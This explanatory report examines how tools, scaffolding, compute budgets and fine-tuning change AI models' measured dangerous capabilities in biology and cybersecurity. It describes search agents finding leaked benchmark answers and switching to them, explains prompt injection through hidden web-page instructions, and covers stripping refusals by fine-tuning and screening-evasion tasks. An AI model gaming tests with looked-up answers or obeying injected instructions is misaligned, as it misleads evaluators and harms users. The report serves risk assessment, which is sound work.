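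*Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, by Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues at SecureBio (2026), shows which parts of a design job tools help with, although it did not include a condition without tools. The team split the redesign of a viral protein into one planning task and eight practical steps, and kept the name of the virus secret. Models had web search at every step. Two steps added a programming library for biology, and one added ProteinMPNN, a program that proposes new sequences for a protein of a given shape.

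Seven of the 15 models refused every task. Among the rest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro did best. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.86 out of 1 at running ProteinMPNN, the same as the average of 11 human experts. Both models beat the experts at picking the most promising designs from AlphaFold3's output, scoring 0.90 and 0.92 against the experts' 0.70. They did worst at working out a design strategy, scoring 0.20 and 0.30. Search could find papers for that step, but the model had to draw its own conclusions from them.

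To estimate success at the whole job, Cai and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's rates of perfect scores on the eight steps. The result for Gemini 3 Pro is about 3%, even though the model was given any correct answers it needed from earlier steps. The result is zero for Claude Sonnet 4, which never got full marks for identifying the parts of the protein that must stay unchanged. These figures could be too low, because an attacker might manage with less than full marks. They still show that software that handles six steps well is little help to a novice if it usually fails at the other two.

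Models also sometimes fail to use the right tool when they have it. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2, two open-weight models, often stopped before calling any tool. DeepSeek's average score for running ProteinMPNN was 0.29 over all runs and 0.97 over those in which it didn't stop early. A real user would probably have told it to continue, so 0.29 likely underestimates what that user could get.

### When search adds little or misleads

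*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner comparison for web search. It tested Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent that looks things up in many steps before answering, on six sets of medical questions with search switched off and on.

| Question set | Search off | Search on | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 89.0% | 91.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU, medical part | 92.0% | 94.9% | 2.9 |
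| Medbullets | 73.2% | 76.2% | 3.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 149 questions | 15.4% | 24.8% | 9.4 |
| MedXpertQA | 28.5% | 40.6% | 12.2 |
| MedMCQA | 72.5% | 87.3% | 14.9 |

Search added little on MedQA and MMLU, where the agent already answered about nine in ten questions correctly without it. A tool can look useless when the test is too easy, so an evaluator who relied on MedQA alone would badly underestimate how much search helps with harder questions.

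Some of the gains arise because agents can find the answers to public benchmarks online. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem, in which an agent comes across material derived from the test while answering a question. In one case an agent found the official answer, saw that it differed from its own and switched to it. A score obtained that way doesn't measure how the agent would do on a question that nobody has answered online.

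Han and colleagues tested three search agents from Perplexity. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, the agents retrieved copies of the test from Hugging Face, a site that hosts data and models, for about 3.4% of the questions. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on the affected questions across their benchmarks fell by about 15%, which changes the overall score by half a point at most. Search as a whole roughly tripled the score of one agent, Sonar Deep Research, on the same exam. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, search made almost no difference.

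Blocking one site doesn't remove every leak, so the team also restricted the search to pages from before the benchmark's release. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam fell further, most visibly for Sonar Deep Research, but stayed well above the scores without search. Pages published after the release had evidently helped by copying or discussing the questions. Much of the benefit still came from older material, which an agent would also have for a real problem.

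Wang, Zhang and colleagues looked for leaks on any site, and distinguished finding a page about the benchmark from finding the answer. On MedQA, the agent found a leaked answer 39 times. Its working answer was right in 8% of these cases just before it found the leak and in 90% just after, with a missing working answer counted as wrong. On MedMCQA, the agent found leaked answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. Judging by the published counts, leaving out those questions lowers its score with search from 87% to about 85%. This is still well above the 72% it scored on the full set without search, though the remaining questions may be easier or harder than the full set.

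Leaks don't always raise a score by much. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without. The number of leaks is therefore a poor measure of how much they inflated the score. To measure that, an evaluator has to block the sources or use questions whose answers are not online.

Contamination matters differently when assessing misuse risk than when ranking models. If the answer to a dangerous question is on a public page, an attacker's agent can find it too, and a high score with search correctly reflects that. The score is misleading when the benchmark's answer is online but the answer to the attacker's own problem is not. For example, a protein-design test might have a published solution, but an attacker who wanted a different protein would find no solution to copy.

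### Tools in developers' own reports

Developers face the same problems when they test their products. When they release a model, they usually publish a system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. When OpenAI launched deep research, its web-searching agent, in February 2025, nobody had made a benchmark for such agents. According to Han and colleagues, the published results for deep research therefore came from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark written for models without internet access.

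Developers have since tried to catch agents that look up the answers. Anthropic (2026) revised the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 after improved detection flagged three more cases of cheating on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. The score dropped from 53.1% to 53.0%, about what three answers are worth on a test that size. This small correction shows that a score with tools depends partly on how carefully the developer inspects the agent's searches.

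For dangerous capabilities, Anthropic and OpenAI have both referred in their system cards to the tasks in ABC-Bench. Each of the three tasks comes with its own tools, as Liu and colleagues describe them:

| Task | Tools switched on |
|---|---|
| Design DNA fragments that join into a given sequence | Command line; Python with a biology library |
| Design fragments that DNA sellers' screening would miss | The same, plus a program for comparing sequences and web search |
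| Write a script for a laboratory robot | Command line; Python with biology and robot libraries; robot simulator; web search |

Liu and colleagues ran eight models through the benchmark, and every model outperformed the median human expert on all three tasks. The experts had up to five hours for each task and no help from AI, and their average scores were 33%, 22% and 20%. The benchmark has no condition without tools, so the results measure each model and its tools together. They can help show that a product is dangerous, but not whether removing its command line would make it safe.

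Safeguards also make the results harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every version of the task on evading screening, although the wording hid the task's purpose. If a developer tests only the released version of a model, a poor score may reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability.

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse websites and operate a computer for its user. In the system card, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, OpenAI announced that it would "treat this launch as high capability in the Biological and Chemical domain" as a precaution. OpenAI's policy calls for stronger safeguards at the "High" level. The decision applied to the model and its tools together, which is the right way to judge misuse risk but does not show how much the tools contributed.

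*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, reports a score of 100% on the ExploitBench benchmark and claims leading results in computer use, browsing and cybersecurity. A model that already scores 100% can't score higher with better tools, so the benchmark can no longer show what additional tools would do.

Tools also give people who are not the model's users a way to manipulate it. Anyone can hide instructions on a web page, and a browsing agent that reads the page may follow them, an attack called prompt injection. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A chatbot without a browser won't come across a malicious document by itself, though it can still read one that its user pastes in.

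Biological tests have moved closer to the work that specialist software does. The automated tests in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, include designing RNA sequences and predicting whether variants of the shell of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy, will package properly. Scores on tasks like these depend heavily on whether the model can write and run its own analysis or has to answer from memory, so they are hard to interpret without a list of the tools it had.

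### From test scores to misuse

Comparing a model's performance with and without a tool can establish that the tool caused an improvement, if everything else stayed the same. It can also show which step improved, which helps a developer decide what to withhold. As in any behavioural test, a failure with tools does not rule out the capability, because an attacker may have a better toolkit, as in the network experiment, or may persist longer with a model that stops early.

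Comparing a model's scores with and without tools does not measure marginal risk, because people can use many of the same tools without a model. Suppose, in an invented example, that amateurs with a search engine answer 40% of a set of questions correctly, while a model answers 15% from memory and 45% with search. Search raises the model's score by 30 points, but amateurs who accept the model's answers score only five points higher than they would by searching themselves. For this reason, trials with human participants often give the control group web search.

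The difference may be larger for a specialist program. An amateur who doesn't know how to run ProteinMPNN gains nothing from having it alone, and the foundation model can't do ProteinMPNN's work by itself. Crediting the whole improvement to either one would therefore be misleading. A better experiment would test people with neither, with each one alone and with both. None of the benchmark studies above did this.

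A large benchmark gain on one task may raise the chance of a successful attack only slightly. If a tool raises the success rate of a design step from 50% to 100% and the other steps stay the same, the chance of completing the whole chain doubles. But if the laboratory work that follows succeeds only 1% of the time, that chance rises from 0.5% to just 1%, and most attempts still fail in the laboratory. If the design step already worked 95% of the time, even a perfect tool would barely change the chance of success. Evaluators therefore need to know where attempts usually fail before they can use a benchmark gain in a risk estimate.

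Benchmarks also don't measure the number of users or their intentions. A browser that adds three points to a test score might increase misuse risk more than a design program that adds thirty, if ten million people have the browser and only a few hundred can run the program.

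## Tests of scaffolding and computing budget

People who can't retrain a model can still get better results from it by changing its instructions, the software around it, the number of attempts it makes or the time it spends on each. Anyone with access to the model can make most of these changes. An evaluator who doesn't test them will probably report a lower score than some users later reach.

### How scores rise without new weights

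Prompting changes the text the model receives. A user can put a few solved examples before the problem (few-shot prompting) or get the model to reason step by step (chain-of-thought prompting). Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and do a limited amount of computation for each, so a problem with many steps is hard to solve in a one-word answer. A model that writes down intermediate results can use them in later steps.

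Scaffolding, the software that carries out a model's commands and returns the results, also manages the model's memory. Models can process only a limited amount of text at once, so on long tasks many scaffolds have the model summarise its work and continue from the summary, a process called compaction.

A user can also collect many answers to the same problem and choose either the most common one (majority voting) or the one rated highest by a verifier, usually a second model trained to rate answers. Longer reasoning instead uses the extra computation for a single attempt, which gives the model more opportunity to detect a mistake and try another approach.

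### When repeated attempts help an attacker

The formula for the chance of at least one success among many attackers, 1 − (1 − p)^n, also applies to one attacker who makes n independent attempts. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, after ten attempts and 88% after twenty.

The attempts may not be independent, though. If a model scores 10% because it always solves one problem in ten and never solves the other nine, it will still score 10% after ten tries at each. Most real tests fall between this extreme and full independence.

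The 65% also assumes that someone can identify the successful attempt. A user who can't tell which of ten answers is correct must choose at random, and will be right only 10% of the time. If the user has a checker that passes every correct answer and one in ten wrong ones, and takes the first answer that passes, the user will be right 46% of the time.

A failed attempt can also end the attack. If each failure has a one-in-five chance of alerting a victim who then shuts the attacker out, an attacker with up to ten tries succeeds only 34% of the time, even when it is obvious to the attacker that a try has worked.

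The conditions for repeated sampling are most favourable for someone looking for a way to break into a common program. The attacker can practise on a private copy, a failed attempt uses only some computation, and it is obvious when the break-in works. The conditions are much worse for someone who wants instructions for growing a virus. Ten different protocols are little use to a novice who would need weeks of laboratory work and scarce materials to test each one. An expert could discard the bad ones by reading them, so repeated sampling may help experts more than novices on this kind of task.

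*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how much models benefit from knowing whether their answers are correct. Six models could submit up to 999 answers to each task. In one condition the model learned after each submission whether it was correct, and in the other it learned only that its answer had been saved. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which the models answered without tools, repeated submissions raised the success rate by 25 percentage points with feedback and 9 without.

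Feedback changed scores by only two to four points on three tests of mathematics and software, perhaps because the models had a command line and could check their own work. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the difference was also only three points on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations without tools.

Even the gains without feedback somewhat overstate how well the models performed. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was correct, although the model didn't know which submission that was. When they counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most of the tests. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

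### Measuring enhancements in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed these methods in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, when most of them were new. They sorted post-training enhancements into five types. The table gives one example of each, with their estimate of how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement.

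| Type | Example | Equivalent increase in training compute | One-off cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Training a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 times on some tests, none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | Over 9 times on some tests | None | Up to 10 times |
| Scaffolding | An agent that explores and rates many possible actions | Over 10 times on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
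| Choosing among solutions | A verifier that picks from 100 answers | Over 26 times on a mathematics test | 0.05% | About 200 times |
| Better data for fine-tuning | A small model that learns from a larger one's explanations | About 10 times | 2.5% | Unchanged |

The third column is the compute-equivalent gain, C′/C. Here C is the compute used to train a model, and C′ is an estimate of the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to match the first model's performance with it.

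The verifier in the table comes from an experiment with two sizes of GPT-3 on mathematical word problems. The smaller model, with 6 billion parameters, generated 100 solutions to each problem, and a verifier chose one. This system outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that had been trained on the same problems but had no verifier. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the larger model had taken 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain from the verifier was equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase in training compute.

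Training the verifier took very little compute, but writing and rating 100 solutions raised the compute needed for each answer about 200-fold. That increase hardly matters to an attacker who needs one good answer, but it could matter a great deal to a fraudster who wants a million personalised messages.

Most of the enhancements in the survey improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a 20-fold increase would. Epoch AI's summary of the same title describes the typical gain as equivalent to 5 to 20 times more compute, at less than 1% of the cost. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and some of its staff worked on the survey.) The researchers worried about what this meant for regulation, because few organisations could afford the roughly $50 million of compute used to train GPT-4, but many could afford to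 enhance a model that someone else had trained.

The individual estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on other researchers' published results, often with only two or three model sizes to compare. Researchers also tend to publish the tests on which their method does best. Some of the large models used for comparison had too little training for their size, which exaggerates the gain. The gain from chain of thought was smaller when the team recalculated it with newer models.

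The measure is also unreliable when more training barely improves the score. For one combination of fine-tuning and majority voting, the calculated gain was 1.2 million, which reflects the mathematics test more than the method. The measure can't be calculated for many agents, because a model without scaffolding can't do the task however much it is trained. A gain on one test applies only to that kind of task, so a verifier for word problems doesn't make a small model as good as a large one at chemistry.

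Developers have since built several of these enhancements into their models. From late 2024 they released "reasoning models", which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, so users no longer have to ask for a chain of thought. Such a model can plan, check its work and change course within a single attempt, which earlier models often did only when a scaffold prompted them to. Multiplying a current model's abilities by the gains from 2023 would therefore overstate what it can do, because the model already includes some of those gains.

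### How much outsiders added to GPT-4

METR (2024), a research non-profit that tests AI agents, compared the improvements made by a model's developer with those that an outside team could add. It used 195 tasks, including programming, repairing servers, answering difficult questions and two very easy hacking challenges. With a simple scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4 completed 5% of the tasks. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023, after post-training, completed 30%. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold produced an improvement of about the same size.

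METR then tried to improve on the released version by rewriting the prompts and adding tools for browsing and editing files. It also had the model propose eight actions at every step and used a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, to choose among them. The success rate rose eight points to 38%, but this gain was not statistically significant because each score had a margin of error of about six points. Two ready-made scaffolds from the internet did noticeably worse than METR's simple one.

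METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has competently tuned it to act as an agent. This conflicts with the 2023 survey less than it appears to, because many of the survey's largest gains came from models with little or no such tuning, and METR also found a large gain when it started from the raw model.

The figures could be wrong in either direction. METR spent only a day or two getting the raw model to work, so the 5% may be too low and OpenAI's contribution too high. On the other hand, METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's service, and someone with the weights might have achieved more. The tasks also didn't test dangerous abilities. OpenAI may have done less to improve those, which would leave an attacker more room to improve them.

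### Two scores on the same day

More recent results show how much a capable model's score can still depend on the test setup. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, in which players score well by finishing in few moves. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs it, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses (the scaffolding through which a tester runs a model). In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other.

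In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts the record when it gets long. The higher-scoring run cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000, and used a lower reasoning setting. With both harnesses at the maximum setting, the score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter.

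OpenAI had already examined this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record became too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model also wrote only a sixth as much, so the improvement didn't come from a larger computing budget.

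OpenAI uses both settings in its own products, so ordinary customers already had them. The Standard harness is useful for comparing developers' models under equal conditions, but it poorly reflects what a customer can get from a given model. Comparing scores from different harnesses is also misleading. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, from The Next Web, describes how news coverage, including the site's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

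Money mattered more in a test of research mathematics. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 difficult problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. The model must write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Each model had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the four other models solved none.

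Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and changes to the agent. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at a total cost of over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. Each successful attempt at the three additional problems cost $363 to $1,384, so the $300 limit would have stopped all of them.

Repeated attempts made little difference for the rest. Astra solved one of the original two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four. It made 172 attempts at the problems it never solved. These results are close to the extreme case in which a model solves each problem either every time or never.

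Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that mathematicians and AI systems had solved a combined 17 of the 68 problems by October 29. Many of those solutions came from a large release of proofs by OpenAI. This total doesn't show that Astra could have solved 17 problems, because other systems and people contributed.

Results on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath Erdős show that changing the harness or budget can greatly alter a measured score. Neither benchmark tests misuse, so the results don't show how much the same change would help someone attack a network or make a weapon.

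### A simulated network attack

AISI has measured how computing budget affects performance on a task much closer to misuse. "The Last Ones" is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from finding out what is on the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens, input and output combined.

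Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that it did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

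| Model | Attempts that completed all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |

With so few attempts, the difference between three and six could be luck. But in three of ten attempts, the newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which the earlier version had never completed.

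According to AISI, no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A test with a low token limit is most likely to miss the long operations that a serious attack requires, because the longest tasks exhaust the budget first. Some shorter tasks also need a large budget. The Decoder reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks only with more than 10 million tokens.

Even 100 million tokens may be too few, since the first version of Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit. McFadyen and colleagues analysed five models on The Last Ones and found that three were still improving. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stopped improving at a low level, and the newer version of Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high one, though it did not complete every step on every attempt.

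These completion rates don't carry over directly to real companies. The simulated network had no active defenders, and actions that would set off an alarm carried no penalty. An attacker with a 30% chance of success per attempt who could restart freely would have a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. But a company that notices the first attempt may prevent a second. A ransomware gang can then move on to another company, because it doesn't care which one pays, so repeated attempts are more useful to it than to a spy with one target.

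AISI's setup could also underestimate an attacker. It used a simple scaffold, and the Incalmo experiment showed how much a specialised toolkit can add.

### Is the elicitation gap growing?

There is good evidence that as models improve, evaluations with a fixed computing budget increasingly underestimate what users can later achieve. METR's agents in 2024 had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens. Several of AISI's agents in 2026 were still improving at 100 million tokens, and AISI found that recent models benefit disproportionately from higher limits.

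McFadyen and colleagues found a similar pattern outside cybersecurity. They raised the token budget from the level typical of published evaluations to between 5 and 30 million tokens, depending on the test. Average scores rose by about 12 points on both Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. Newer models solved a larger share of the tasks on all six benchmarks in this part of the analysis, and the gains were usually largest on the hardest tasks.

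The same study also compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. When one correct answer among the ten counted as success, ten attempts did better on average on all five tests, but the advantage was smaller for newer models. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. Repeated submissions also tended to help newer models less on Humanity's Last Exam and on TerminalBench, a test of command-line work. These trends are based on only six models, and the FrontierMath sample had 12 problems.

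Larger budgets made little difference on some tests. Exceeding the usual limits added 1.3 points on TerminalBench and 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, though the usual limits there were already high. GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of AISI's six longest individual hacking tasks with only 2.5 million tokens. It needed a higher limit only for the sixth, so a larger budget could do little to improve its results on these tasks.

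These findings are consistent if the gap has more than one cause. Prompts, voting and fresh starts make up for weaknesses that developers are gradually training out of their models, so omitting them matters less over time. A tight budget or a harness that discards the model's reasoning matters more as models become able to make use of longer working periods. If so, the gap is growing for evaluators who test long tasks on small budgets, and may be shrinking for those who use large budgets and the developer's recommended settings.

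The evidence for the second half of that judgement is weaker. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold throughout and describe their results as a lower bound, so a more inventive user might get considerably better performance from the newest models. None of these researchers went back to an old model years later to see how much users had improved its performance.

The relevant gap also depends on the attacker's resources. McFadyen and colleagues note that scores at high budgets indicate what well-resourced groups could achieve, while scores at low budgets indicate what people with little money could achieve. A test capped at 2.5 million tokens might therefore give a fairly good estimate of what an amateur could do but badly underestimate what a state could do.

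## Fine-tuning tests and open-weight release

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, unlike better prompts, better scaffolds or larger computing budgets. It trains the model further, which can mean giving it examples to imitate or rewarding it for good results (reinforcement learning). This training can add skill in a field such as virology, make the model better at using a tool such as a browser, or make it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

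Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune the model. Tests of the published version then reveal little about the versions other people will make from it, so the developer has to estimate how dangerous the worst of those versions could be.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025, when it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Other developers had recently estimated the harm from such releases from how often their models refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, considered this inadequate because a determined attacker can retrain the model. So before the release, they tried to make the larger model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

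The researchers assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They used the same training software that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models, which few attackers could match. One version they trained almost never refused unsafe requests. They trained others for biology, with a web browser, and for hacking, with a browser and a command line that had security software installed.

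They compared the results with three open-weight models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. For biology they used a version of o3 that didn't refuse, to approximate what an attacker might get by jailbreaking o3.

In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on a test of unwritten laboratory knowledge but did worse on the other three internal tests. On four tests from SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's model with browsing. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, though often by a small margin. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training on exercises made for that task.

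Most of the improvement came from giving the model a browser and stopping its refusals. On one set of questions about planning biological attacks, for example, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model outscored the experts. Taking a majority vote among many answers did not improve the results.

The hacking results were much weaker. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 competition challenges, then tested it on harder ones written for professionals. Its score rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. Every model, including o3, failed all five simulated network attacks unless the researchers gave it hints. The browser helped the fine-tuned model make progress only 4% of the time, and the model usually didn't try to use it. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management, clumsy use of tools and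 stopping too soon.

Wallace and colleagues estimated that solving 75% of the professional challenges at least once would take about 367 attempts at each. That many attempts may be practical for a well-funded group working on its own machines but would probably deter an attacker who has to stay unnoticed on someone else's network.

Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the openly available biological capability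 but would not substantially advance it.

### How well the conclusion holds

Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open-weight models for harm or give them the same tools as gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated those models' capabilities. With equal treatment, gpt-oss's lead would probably have been smaller, and so would the risk it added.

The comparison with o3 is less reassuring. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, but o3 had matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Only weeks before the release, OpenAI had also treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology. A model that roughly equals o3 on biology tests may therefore be close to the High threshold, and the tests had margins of error of several points.

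Total risk can become high even if each release adds little. Suppose each new open-weight model scores two points higher than the best one before it. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little risk, but after ten releases the best score has risen by 20 points. Wallace and colleagues recognise this danger and recommend that developers consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

The zero scores on the simulated networks are weak evidence about what gpt-oss could do with a better toolkit. Wallace and colleagues used a simple scaffold and acknowledge that a more elaborate one could improve performance. Nobody knows whether gpt-oss would have gained as much from a more elaborate scaffold as Claude Sonnet 4 did in the Incalmo experiment.

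Later users also have advantages that the researchers lacked. The weights of gpt-oss will stay the same, while scaffolds improve and computing gets cheaper. A state could spend more than a few million dollars and collect better data, such as examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, which the hacking exercises did not include.

Some evidence from 2026 suggests that a well-resourced team can improve an existing model further. In August, two months after releasing GLM-5.2, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. According to the announcement, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the new model "uses the same base model as GLM-5.2" and all the gains came from post-training. By October, GLM-5.3 led open-weight models on Epoch AI's index of cyber capability, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A criminal gang could not easily repeat this, because Z.ai had its own engineers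 and knew the model well. But METR's tentative finding that outsiders struggle to improve a competently tuned model is, given this result, a poor guide to what a rich company or a state could do.

Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker might gain little from briefly training a model on biology texts to add back knowledge that its developer had removed. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biology data in gpt-oss's training, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. The comparison doesn't show whether the same is true of models from which developers have removed nearly all such texts, as O'Brien and colleagues did in *Deep Ignorance*.

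### Tests of open models in 2026

Few developers have published anything as thorough since. In August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters that can run on a powerful home computer. Meta's model card, reproduced in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, bases the safety case on comparisons with other open models. On a virology troubleshooting test, Muse Glimmer scored 37%, compared with 43.5% for Gemma 4 31B and 33.7% for Qwen3.6 27B, which are similar in size, and 48% for the much larger Kimi K3. Meta concluded that Muse Glimmer was unlikely to make new threats possible. It inferred, without testing directly, that the model's cyber risk was moderate or lower, because Muse Glimmer is weaker than Meta's closed model, Muse Spark.

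The model card describes no attempt to fine-tune Muse Glimmer for harm. The comparison with Kimi K3 is reasonable evidence that an attacker would do better to start from Kimi K3, but it does not show that either model is safe. Kimi K3's developer had published its weights only shortly before.

Muse Spark shows why a closed model's safety case can't carry over to an open one. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* found that the model probably reached "high risk" in chemistry and biology before safeguards were applied, and Meta relied on those safeguards to justify releasing it. If Meta published the same weights, the assessment without safeguards would be the relevant one. The headline of Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* also mentioned a forthcoming open Muse Spark 1.2. Meta would need a test like the one for gpt-oss before deciding whether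 to publish a model of that kind.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested GLM-5.2 a few weeks after its release. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. The model solved 39% of a set of difficult hacking challenges, compared with 70.5% for GPT-5.5. It refused most openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but it refused none of ten requests to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did.

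In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, while it was available only through hosted services. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated network attack, in one of ten attempts. It averaged 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Given 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the leading models did so for 20 of them on average. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Moonshot later published the weights (TechInformed, *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*).

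These government assessments tested the models as their developers supplied them. CAISI did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed, and it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The capability results call for the same caution, because neither assessment reports fine-tuning a model to improve its hacking. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that developers treat worst-case fine-tuning tests as necessary before an open release. By that standard, the published evidence for these 2026 releases is incomplete.

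### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

Publishing the weights can raise nearly every factor in the risk formula at once. It adds users and makes safeguards easy to avoid. It also raises the chance that an attempt succeeds, because users can attach any tools and fine-tune the model for their purpose. The developer can't count the users, because people can copy the model and pass it on without telling anyone.

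Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through the developer's service, an option between fully closed access and open-weight release. The customer uploads training data, and the developer runs the training and keeps the resulting weights.

| | Closed model | Fine-tuning through the developer's service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Users can connect their own software, but requests still pass through the developer's servers | Same as for a closed model | Users choose the tools, and the developer sees nothing |
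| Users | Developer can count, check and ban accounts | Same as for a closed model | Developer can't count or exclude users |
| Changes to the weights | Only the developer makes them | Developer can inspect the data and test the result | Anyone can make any change |
| Withdrawal | Possible | Possible, including for a single customer's version | Impossible in practice once copies have spread |

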